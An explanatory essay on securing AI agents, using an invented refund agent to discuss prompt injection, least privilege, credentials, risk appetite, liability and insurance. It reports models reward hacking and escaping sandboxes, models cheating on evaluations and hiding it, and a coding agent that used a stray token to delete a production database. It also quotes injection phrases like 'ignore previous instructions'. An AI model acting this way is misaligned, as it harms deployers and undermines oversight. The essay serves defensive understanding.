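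The checks can also be unreliable. Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards behaved inconsistently, often because the checker was another language model. One called this "another point of failure". If the retailer added a second model that caught 90% of the 117 faulty requests a day, about 12 would still get through. But the 90% figure may come from tests on assorted errors. If both models misread the refund policy in the same way, the checker will miss far more than 10% of the errors the agent actually makes.

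Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. Those teams relied largely on restrictions such as read-only access to keep their agents secure. The refund agent can't be read-only because it has to issue refunds.

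## How security teams assess data access and credentials

The refund agent has to pay out money, so the retailer's security officer can limit the harm it could do but can't rule it out. She assumes that the agent will one day make a serious mistake or follow a fraudster's instructions, and she asks what its reach would be, meaning everything it could read, change or destroy with the credentials available to it.

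She starts from this assumption because nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. Tests cover a sample of situations, and attackers look for the ones the tests missed. Even with GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% resistance to prompt injection, a fraudster who sent the refund agent 1,000 prompt injections would have about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9979^1000, if the attempts were independent). One success may be enough for him because the payment credential has no limit.

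Permissions are easier to check than behaviour because the security officer can read the whole list. A payment service that rejects every refund above $200 will do so whether the agent misread the policy, obeyed a fraudster or had its credential stolen. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, says in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that tightly limited agents "simply cannot access what they were never granted". This holds only if the agent can't exploit a flaw in the software that enforces the limits, which is less certain now that models can break into hardened browsers.

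Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom take much the same position in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency until security practices and tests mature. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. By that standard, the refund agent shouldn't be running with its current credentials.

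An agent can cause harm even when no one attacks it. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had then removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

### Treating a model as an insider

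Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued on 10 October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. Security teams use this term for the danger that someone with authorised access will cause harm through that access, knowingly or not. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the same idea to models that government agencies use.

According to the Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, Nadella considers AI models insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He does not say that models are malicious. Engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code, but they can't trace a model's output to particular training data, so a company can't establish that a model is trustworthy by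 inspecting it.

Nadella's remedy is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", as quoted by Mijares Torres (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven principles, including that the company decides, independently of the model, what the model can access. The model must not be able to give itself further permissions. Nadella also tells companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised. This works better as a design rule than as a belief about models, since nobody would give a payment tool to an agent if they really thought a criminal controlled it.

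Microsoft supplies models and infrastructure to other companies, so it benefits if they conclude that the right controls make powerful models safe to use. But the argument is familiar, because employers already limit what their staff can do. The retailer might let a new clerk refund up to $100 and see only the records of customers she is serving, however good her references. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes trusting someone as giving them access to things we value, and argues that some methods for managing human insiders also suit AI.

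Other methods that work for a clerk don't work for an agent. The clerk knows that the retailer can dismiss or prosecute her for dishonesty, and she would need days to issue as many refunds as an agent could issue in an hour. Both differences are reasons to set tighter limits for the agent than for the clerk.

### Why prompt injection remains unsolved

Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, is the clearest way for an outsider to make an agent act against its owner's interests. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. He needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter gives the model the CV.

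David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form where a name should go, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep their own commands separate from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

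A language model has no strict separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions and outside material as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize their instructions, mark the outside material as data, or run a filter that looks for attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but none guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the outside material. For example, a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" fails if the attacker words the request differently.

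David C concluded in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. OpenAI's tests indicate that models have since become better at resisting it. This is consistent with his argument, since he expected defenses to reduce the rate of successful attacks, but not to zero.

He suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on his behalf. The six agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to any part of a company's file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that the security team might have needed to catch him.

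At worst, a prompt injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C likes a rule, from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, a refund agent could read the record of the customer who wrote to it, but no other customer's.

Applied strictly, the rule would also remove the payment tool, because customers can't issue their own refunds. The retailer could get around this by letting the agent propose a refund while ordinary software checks that the order exists, belongs to this customer and cost at least the amount requested. A customer could still convince the model that a sofa had arrived damaged when it hadn't. David C says that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

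OWASP (2025), a community that publishes software security guidance, compiled the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* with more than 100 experts. The list also covers prompt injection, and its first three entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege. One attack on the refund agent could involve all three. Hidden text in a customer's message could change the agent's goal, the agent would then misuse the payment tool, and its unlimited credential would let the payment go through.

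*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects most of its ten risks to real events. Its example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The list records expert judgement about what can go wrong. A security officer can use it to check that she hasn't overlooked a type of attack, but not to estimate how likely each type is.

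### Mapping the refund agent's reach

The security officer first lists the accounts the agent uses and the credentials it could obtain. She includes credentials nobody meant to give it, such as a key a programmer left in a file on the same machine. If she finds only the two credentials she already knew about, she then compares what each one allows with what the agent needs to handle a request.

| Credential | What one request needs | What the credential allows |
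|---|---|---|
| Payment | One refund, on average $60, for an order this customer placed | Refunds of any amount |
| Database | One customer's record | Reading every customer's record |

Both credentials allow far more than the task requires. If the retailer has a million customers, the agent can read all million records but needs at most 2,000 a day. The database credential is read-only, so its misuse would expose data but not change or delete it. The payment credential lets the agent move money, which the retailer may not be able to get back.

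Connected systems can widen an attacker's reach. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent with a scheduling component from another supplier. The agent checked its permissions only at startup and still relies on the old approvals, so an attacker who takes over the component can use the agent to reach sensitive account functions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The security officer therefore has to check the systems around the refund agent as well as the agent itself.

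Next she traces where untrusted text enters. It can come from the customer's message, but the customer may also have typed a delivery note in the customer record or a gift message in the order. An attack could therefore arrive at any of the agent's first three steps. Tools can also return text that contains instructions. The refund policy is a safer source if outsiders can't edit it.

She also looks for ways data could leave the system. The agent ends each request by writing to the customer, so a fraudster who got it to read other people's records could also get it to include them in the reply, without breaking into the database or intercepting anything.

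The security officer now imagines that the agent works for a thief. It could copy customers' addresses into its replies or pay $5,000 on a $60 order. If it paid that much on all 2,000 requests in a day, the retailer would lose $10 million, and the credential would allow it to pay even more. She ignores how likely this is because she wants to know the worst that could happen.

Finally, she reduces the agent's access, following the principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs. A limit of $200 per refund would reduce the worst day's loss to $400,000, assuming one refund per request. If the payment service also accepted only one refund per order, for no more than the amount the customer had claimed and paid, the worst day's loss would be $120,000, the total if every request were granted.

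Once a customer has logged in, the retailer's software could give the agent access to only that customer's database record. The login has to determine which record the agent can open, because if the agent chose it from the customer's message, a fraudster could claim to be someone else. With both changes, a successful injection could still get a customer an undeserved refund on his own order, but it could no longer expose everyone's data or empty the retailer's account.

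Least privilege is easy to apply here because the agent takes the same six steps every time. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. A coding agent, for example, may have to open files that its developers did not foresee. If its access is tightly limited, it will often get stuck, but if the limits are loose, an attacker who hijacks it gains a lot. The six agencies recommend starting with little access, adding more as the agent proves reliable, and removing access after failures.

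### Short-lived credentials and separate identities

Limiting what a credential can do works best when teams also limit how long it lasts. The six agencies advise organisations to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, the agent should have to request a credential at the moment it needs one. If the refund agent received a token for order 4417 that expired after five minutes, a thief who found it in a log the next day couldn't use it.

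Token expiry protects much less against a hijacked agent than against a stolen token, because the agent receives a fresh, valid token with each new request. Narrow permissions help in both cases, so the security officer should deal with the missing payment limit before worrying about how often the credential changes. Some systems also tie a token to its rightful holder, which makes a stolen copy harder to use. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

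The six agencies also want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys and an entry in a central register. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. Separate identities make the other controls practical, though they don't themselves reduce what an agent can do. If five programs share an account, the account needs enough permissions for all five, and nobody can tell from its log which program issued a refund. The security officer also can't shut out one program without stopping the other four.

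Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, sets out NIST's ten principles in this area, which he wrote with three colleagues. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, an agent should have a distinct identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it may do should not depend on what it decides to try. NIST accepts that current standards do not yet meet every principle. Its practical guide is still some way off, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project as still soliciting comments. (US federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

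### How credentials become exposed

Many of the ways agents' credentials leak are older than agents. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post from August, Fisher (2026) warns against carrying bad habits over to agents from people's accounts and ordinary software. One such habit, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, is leaving keys as plain text in configuration files and logs. Anyone who can read the file can copy the key, and so can an agent working on the same machine.

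An employee may give an agent her login because it is quicker than setting up a new account. The agent then inherits every permission she has built up over the years, and the log records its actions under her name. It can also work across many tools far faster than she could, so permissions that did little harm when only she used them may become dangerous. If the refund agent used the head of customer service's login, it might be able to read staff records as well as customers' addresses.

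If nobody replaces a credential, a thief who obtains it can use it for as long as it works. That can be longer than the agent is in use, since a team may stop using an agent without cancelling its keys. A security officer who lists only active agents is unlikely to notice the leftover keys.

### What surveys can show

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online (Baron, 2026). Agents used shared or generic accounts in 43% of organisations, acted under a human user's identity in 31%, and had dedicated identities in 36%. These figures overlap because many organisations used more than one approach. A third of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and another 9% said rarely or never. While 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, only 21% agreed strongly.

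Teams may take shortcuts because borrowing an existing account takes only minutes. About 43% of the survey's respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took between one and ten days of engineering work.

The Alliance surveyed a further 418 IT and security professionals online in the same month. In the past year, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents, although 68% were highly confident that they could see the agents they ran (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Sixty-five percent reported at least one incident involving an agent in that year. Only 11% automatically blocked actions that exceeded an agent's scope. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully (Cloud Security Alliance, *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, 2026).

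Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* covers 306 CISOs and other security executives in six countries, with data finalised in June 2026. Fewer than half were confident they could identify all their AI agents (47%) or control what those agents accessed (46%). Twenty-one percent used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions to manage agents' access, and 81% were concerned about excessive access.

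Companies that sell products for managing agents' identities sponsored all three surveys. Aembit paid for the survey of 228 people and Token Security for the survey of 418, and each helped write its questionnaire. Okta recommends its own product in its report. These companies gain when security officers feel they have lost control, and some headline figures are more alarming than the answers behind them. According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" agents' actions from people's, but that figure includes everyone who chose an answer weaker than "very clearly".

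Other figures need similar care. Okta reports that only 12% of US respondents felt fully aligned with their board and senior executives on acceptable AI risk, but that is about five people in a US sample of about 43. In the survey of 418, no respondent said that incidents had no material business impact, possibly because people counted only incidents that had done damage. Baron's 43% and Okta's 21% don't show that shared accounts became half as common in six months, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

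The surveys are still useful evidence of ordinary practice. Security professionals have little reason to falsely admit that they don't know how often their organisation's credentials change, since the admission reflects badly on them. Respondents across the surveys also reported that shared accounts are common, and most worried about excessive access. But these answers are people's beliefs about their own organisations, and nobody checked them against actual lists of permissions.

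They also can't show that organisations with tighter permissions have fewer incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term study has yet compared incident rates between organisations that adopt specific technical controls and those that rely on broader governance. He expects specific controls to work better, because multi-factor login reduced breaches in ordinary computing. Wang reports a similar effect from short-lived credentials in cloud systems. Both have a commercial interest, since Koyejo co-founded an AI security company and Wang's employer, 1Password, sells tools for managing credentials.

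For the refund agent, the case for cutting access does not depend much on such studies, because the retailer can calculate how far each limit reduces the largest possible loss. But the security officer can't choose the limit alone, because a $200 ceiling would stop a thief from taking $5,000 at once but would also block a legitimate $900 refund for a damaged sofa.

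## How business owners decide what to authorise

The business owner at the retailer has to decide whether stopping a $5,000 theft is worth blocking a genuine $900 refund. Business owners consider an AI system safe enough when an accountable person understands the remaining risk, has accepted it, and has set limits on it.

Owners start from the fact that every useful system carries some risk. Michael von Gablenz, head of AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re, says in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) that no technical method can fully prevent a model from making errors, because every statistical model has some uncertainty. The clerks who handled refunds before the agent also made errors, and some could have stolen. If the security officer blocks the agent, the retailer goes back to those risks, pays more to process each refund and makes customers wait longer.

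How much risk is worth accepting depends on the use. An error rate of 1% may be fine for $60 refunds but intolerable for medical prescriptions. The owner also has to accept the risk knowingly. A manager who approves the refund agent without learning that its payment credential has no limit hasn't decided whether to accept that risk.

### Delegated authority, for staff and for agents

Companies already let people they can't fully vet spend their money. They do it through delegated authority: someone with the power to spend passes part of it to someone else, within stated limits, and remains answerable for the result. At the retailer, a clerk might refund up to $100 alone, a supervisor up to $1,000, and the head of customer service any amount. (These limits are invented, as are all the retailer's figures below.)

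Spending limits are usually combined with separation of duties and escalation. Separation of duties means that no single person controls every step of a payment. For example, the clerk who grants a refund can't also change the bank account it goes to, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority when it exceeds a limit or looks odd.

Spending limits carry over to an agent easily, provided that the payment service enforces them. They should apply to the whole order as well as to each payment, or the agent could get around them by refunding a $900 sofa in five payments of $180. Separation of duties is harder to copy, because two agents running on the same model might misread the refund policy in the same way, which two clerks seldom do. A finance clerk or ordinary software therefore makes a better second check than a second agent.

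Escalation by amount also works, since software can send every request above $200 to a person, though that person may not catch the bad ones. Escalation by judgement is less dependable. A clerk who feels uneasy about a customer can ask her supervisor, but an agent will hand over a doubtful case only if the model identifies it as doubtful and stops. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it tended to go ahead without checking first.

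The agent can also give away far more than a clerk under the same limit, because it works faster. A clerk who spends six minutes on each request handles 80 in an eight-hour day, so with a $100 limit she can give away at most $8,000. The agent handles 2,000 requests, so it could give away $200,000. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* makes a similar point about honest mistakes. An employee's bad email reaches one customer, while an AI system may repeat an error across the whole customer base before anyone notices. According to Newsmax, one commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy.

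The Mills Review, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in July 2026, has a scale for how much a firm delegates to AI. Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* lists its five levels, whose names seem to describe the person's role. An Operator gets help from the AI on request, a Collaborator plans and acts with it, and a Consultant gives guidance while the AI leads. An Approver signs off key steps that the AI has prepared, and an Observer monitors while it carries out approved actions. An owner can choose different levels for different actions. For example, staff could be Observers when the refund agent issues refunds up to $200 and Approvers for larger ones.

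### Risk appetite

The owner's limits should follow from the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it has decided to accept in pursuit of its aims. A board usually states this in broad terms, and managers turn it into numbers. Suppose the retailer's board will tolerate wrong refunds on up to 1.5% of requests and a loss of up to $100,000 from any one incident, but no incident that exposes large numbers of customer records.

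The refund agent meets the first condition, because 20 wrong refunds in 2,000 requests is 1%. It fails the other two, because one credential lets it pay out any amount and the other lets it read every record. An owner who took the board's limits seriously would side with the security officer and refuse to authorise the agent until its permissions changed.

It helps to write the risk appetite down, because senior people don't all fear the same losses. For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 105 chief executives and 316 CISOs, between 25 August and 1 October 2025. Asked which cyber risks concerned them most for their organisation, chief executives put fraud and phishing first and AI vulnerabilities second, while CISOs put ransomware first and supply chain disruption second. Both groups put software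 vulnerabilities third. The Forum infers that chief executives want to prevent financial losses and prepare for new threats, and that CISOs concentrate on keeping operations running.

That may well be right, but it is weak evidence about how either group would judge an AI system. The question was about cyber risks in general, so a chief executive could choose AI vulnerabilities without having a particular system in mind. The ranking doesn't include percentages, so first and second place may have been almost level. It also compares chief executives and CISOs as groups, rather than pairing those from the same company. Few chief executives are themselves the business owner of a system such as a refund agent.

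Chief executives' most common security concerns about generative AI were similar to those of survey respondents overall. Thirty percent of chief executives named data leaks as their main concern and 28% named attackers' growing abilities, compared with 34% and 29% of all respondents. Only 9% of chief executives chose legal concerns. The World Economic Forum also reports that AI vulnerabilities ranked first among chief executives of highly resilient organisations and fourth among those whose organisations had insufficient resilience, but the published percentages suggest that these groups had only about 27 and 16 members.

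### Expected loss and savings

To decide whether the agent is worth its routine mistakes, the owner can calculate its expected loss by multiplying how often mistakes happen by the average loss from each one. Twenty wrong refunds a day at $60 each give an expected loss of $1,200 a day. The owner then compares the agent with the staff it would replace. In this invented comparison, staff cost $25 an hour and spend six minutes on each request. The agent's handling cost includes the model, the software and the people who take over difficult cases.

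| Cost per day | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handling 2,000 requests | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Wrong refunds at $60 each | $600 (10 refunds) | $1,200 (20 refunds) |
| Total | $5,600 | $2,200 |

The agent makes twice as many mistakes but still saves $3,400 a day, which the retailer would give up by not using it. The comparison also helps the owner decide how much to spend on safeguards. A check that halved the agent's wrong refunds would save $600 a day, so on these figures it wouldn't be worth paying $2,000 a day for.

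The table leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Each loses about $60, but the retailer keeps the money, so these errors look like savings in its accounts. The owner has to count them deliberately, perhaps by having someone review a sample of refusals.

### The rare loss that an average hides

The table also leaves out the $1.2 million theft that might happen once in a thousand days. Including it cuts the agent's average advantage to $2,200 a day. The retailer has about a 31% chance of at least one theft in a year (1 − 0.999^365). The agent saves about $1.24 million in a year without a theft. One theft would wipe out nearly all of that, and two would leave the retailer more than $1.1 million worse off than if it had kept its staff.

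The average also depends on a guess about how often thefts happen. If they happened every 353 days instead of every 1,000, the agent would only break even, and the retailer has too little experience of stolen agent credentials to tell those two rates apart. The owner should therefore keep separate figures for the expected loss from routine errors and the most that a single incident could cost. The second figure doesn't depend on how often incidents happen.

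A cap on refunds per hour limits the second figure. Requests average $5,000 an hour. Suppose they reach $15,000 in the busiest hour. The owner could have the payment service refuse further refunds once the hour's total reaches that amount. If staff noticed a theft and cancelled the credential within four hours, the thief could take at most $60,000, which is within the board's $100,000 limit. Taking $1.2 million at that rate would take 80 hours.

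The cap has to be set in dollars. A cap of 250 refunds an hour would do little to limit losses, because the credential allows a single refund of any size. The maximum loss also depends on how quickly someone reacts. If the theft began on a Friday evening and nobody checked for 60 hours, the thief could take $900,000 without exceeding the cap, so the retailer needs an alarm that goes off well before Monday.

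With the loss held to $60,000, the owner no longer needs a good estimate of how often thefts happen, because they would have to happen about every 18 days to cancel out the savings. The cap also leaves room for the $900 sofa, which a person can approve under the rule for refunds above $200. Its main drawback comes on unusual days, such as after a product recall, when genuine refunds might reach $15,000 in an hour and customers would have to wait until somebody raised the cap.

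A payment cap does not protect customer records. If an attacker copied them all, much of the harm would fall on customers, who never agreed to the risk. I think this is the weakest point in the business owner's position.

A business owner can accept a loss on the company's behalf, but shouldn't be the only one to decide what customers have to tolerate, especially when the savings go to the owner's budget.

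### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

The law makes the company bear some of its customers' losses. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller who had already flown could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. But the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

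In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

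The decision does not bind other courts. Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the decision doesn't settle whether well-drafted terms would have protected it. Still, if the refund agent promises a customer money that the policy doesn't allow, the retailer is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent.

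The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This covers the model developer, the product developer and the retailer. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The rule removes a defence without making anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, other people's share of the fault, and whether the harm was foreseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers can't foresee. The retailer might therefore argue that nobody could have expected what its agent did, but it would struggle to argue this about a theft through a payment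 credential that it knew had no limit.

In UK finance, regulators can also act against individual senior managers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Senior Managers Regime allows this when a manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. The regime would apply to senior managers at a bank that ran a similar agent, but not to those at an ordinary retailer. A written record of the risks, the limits and the reasons for accepting them could help such a manager show that they took reasonable steps.

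To govern AI, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on this regime and on its Consumer Duty, which sets standards for how firms treat retail customers. Slaughter and May (2026) report that it plans a guide to good and poor practice but no separate AI rulebook. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Mills Review found the regime robust where people act as Operators, Collaborators or Consultants. According to the law firm TLT, the Review raises more concern about the opacity of more delegated systems. A bank's refund agent would be one of these systems.

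### What insurers will cover

An owner can pass some of the remaining loss to an insurer, though perhaps less than the owner assumes. Companies commonly rely on commercial general liability insurance for claims by outsiders. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some breaches of privacy.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal (2026), form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any trained model that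 can create content or responses (Big “I”, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), so the refund agent would count.

These exclusions would not affect most wrong refunds, because a refund paid in error injures nobody and damages no property. They could matter if the agent sent one customer's address to another and the first customer sued. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors. It removes cover for claims arising from the use or development of AI.

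Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will apply such exclusions. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that AIG and Chubb can use Verisk's forms if they choose. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere. Another broker, Aon, classes more than 90% of insured AI risk as "silent", meaning the policy neither promises to cover AI losses nor excludes them. An owner can't safely subtract silent cover from the worst-case loss, because the company may have to fight the insurer to get paid.

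The retailer's other policies may not help much either. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) says that AI exclusions are still uncommon in cyber insurance, and that a company whose systems an AI agent attacks may well have cover. But the cyber policy of the company that ran the agent won't automatically pay for harm to others. The law firm Honigman says that insurance against technology errors is meant for firms that sell technology, so it probably wouldn't cover a claim against a retailer using someone else's model.

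Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for model errors, and Armilla, a specialist, tests models for weaknesses before it agrees to insure them. A quote from one of these insurers would tell the owner how much loss an outsider with money at stake expects, which might be worth knowing even if the retailer didn't buy the policy.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They could classify 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these 461, they classed 52.7% as covered, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. They treat the share covered as an upper limit because they used marketing and other public material rather than signed contracts.

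Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covered or excluded an agent that has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send messages out. This combination is especially risky, and they advise companies to remove one of the three before relying on insurance. The refund agent does all three. It has to read customers' messages and answer them, so the retailer would have to start with its access to private data, as the security officer proposed.

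## Does safety depend on the model or on its permissions?

The retailer could make its refund agent safer by running it on a better-behaved model or by limiting what its credentials allow it to do. Developers mostly judge safety by the model's abilities and conduct, while security officers judge it by the limits that other software enforces.

Developers can point out that a $200 limit would let through nearly all of the agent's 20 wrong refunds a day. Only a model that reads the refund policy more accurately will make fewer of them. Any useful agent also needs some permissions it could misuse.

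Security officers say nobody can promise how a model will behave. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also says developers can't yet guarantee this. Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* argues that a mediocre model that can change a lot of data may be more dangerous than a stronger one that can change very little.

### How much models differ

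Models behave very differently under the same conditions. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which runs the same 17 sets of tests on models from many developers. One set measures reward hacking, where a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs over 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

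A refund agent might cheat by marking a difficult case as resolved without looking up the order. If 100 of its 2,000 daily requests offered such a chance, and it cheated as often as in the tests, the best of these models would cheat less than once a day and the worst about 63 times. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sets a target very close to 0% because agents get such chances many times a day. The report also warns that a model that cheats when little is at stake may cause worse problems when the stakes are higher. That seems plausible, since models often learn to cheat from training that rewards them for passing a check, but counting small cheats can't prove it.

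The gap is even wider for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google DeepMind made both the model that best resisted injection and the one with the 62.8% cheating rate, so a retailer can't choose a model by its developer alone.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it also does private work for AI developers. It built 12 of the 17 sets of tests with Nvidia, whose models did badly on cheating and injection, so the results show little sign of favouritism towards Nvidia.

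Anthropic's tests come closer to what a security officer worries about. The company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

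Changing the model reduced this by about 92%, but the newest model still went outside in more than 50 scenarios. A security officer would want to know what it found there.

The AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. All five cheated, but the more capable models were no more likely to do so (Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026)). The Institute concludes that cheating depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is, which supports the developers' belief that they can improve a model's conduct. But The Decoder reports that the Institute also warns that the same rate of cheating could do more harm as models improve, because more capable models can find methods that are harder to detect.

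### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data those businesses depended on. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* identifies the agent as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor, and says the deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

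PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent was trying to fix something else and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file on the user's machine and used it to send a single command to delete the storage volume that held the production data. Railway's software checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume at once.

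The token gave access to everything in the user's account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project, but its setup process didn't make the difference obvious, and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed.

Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of the same volume, but the API, the separate interface that programs use, deleted it immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Railway keeps further backups off site in case of disasters, and on 27 April the founder of PocketOS announced that the company had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026)). Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those made through the API, and also delays the deletion of backups.

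A model developer would start with the agent's decision to act on a guess about what the task allowed instead of asking. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for much the same fault. If the agent had stopped to ask, it would not have used the token.

A product developer would ask why an agent doing routine work had access to live data. Railway lets its customers keep production separate from staging, a copy of the system for trying things out. If the agent had been limited to staging, the same mistake would have done very little damage. The developer might also add tests in which deleting something looks like the quickest fix, to see how often the agent deletes it.

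A security officer would look at the token, which was long-lived, covered the whole account and was stored in a file that any program on the machine could read. A thief or a badly written script could have used it to delete the database just as easily.

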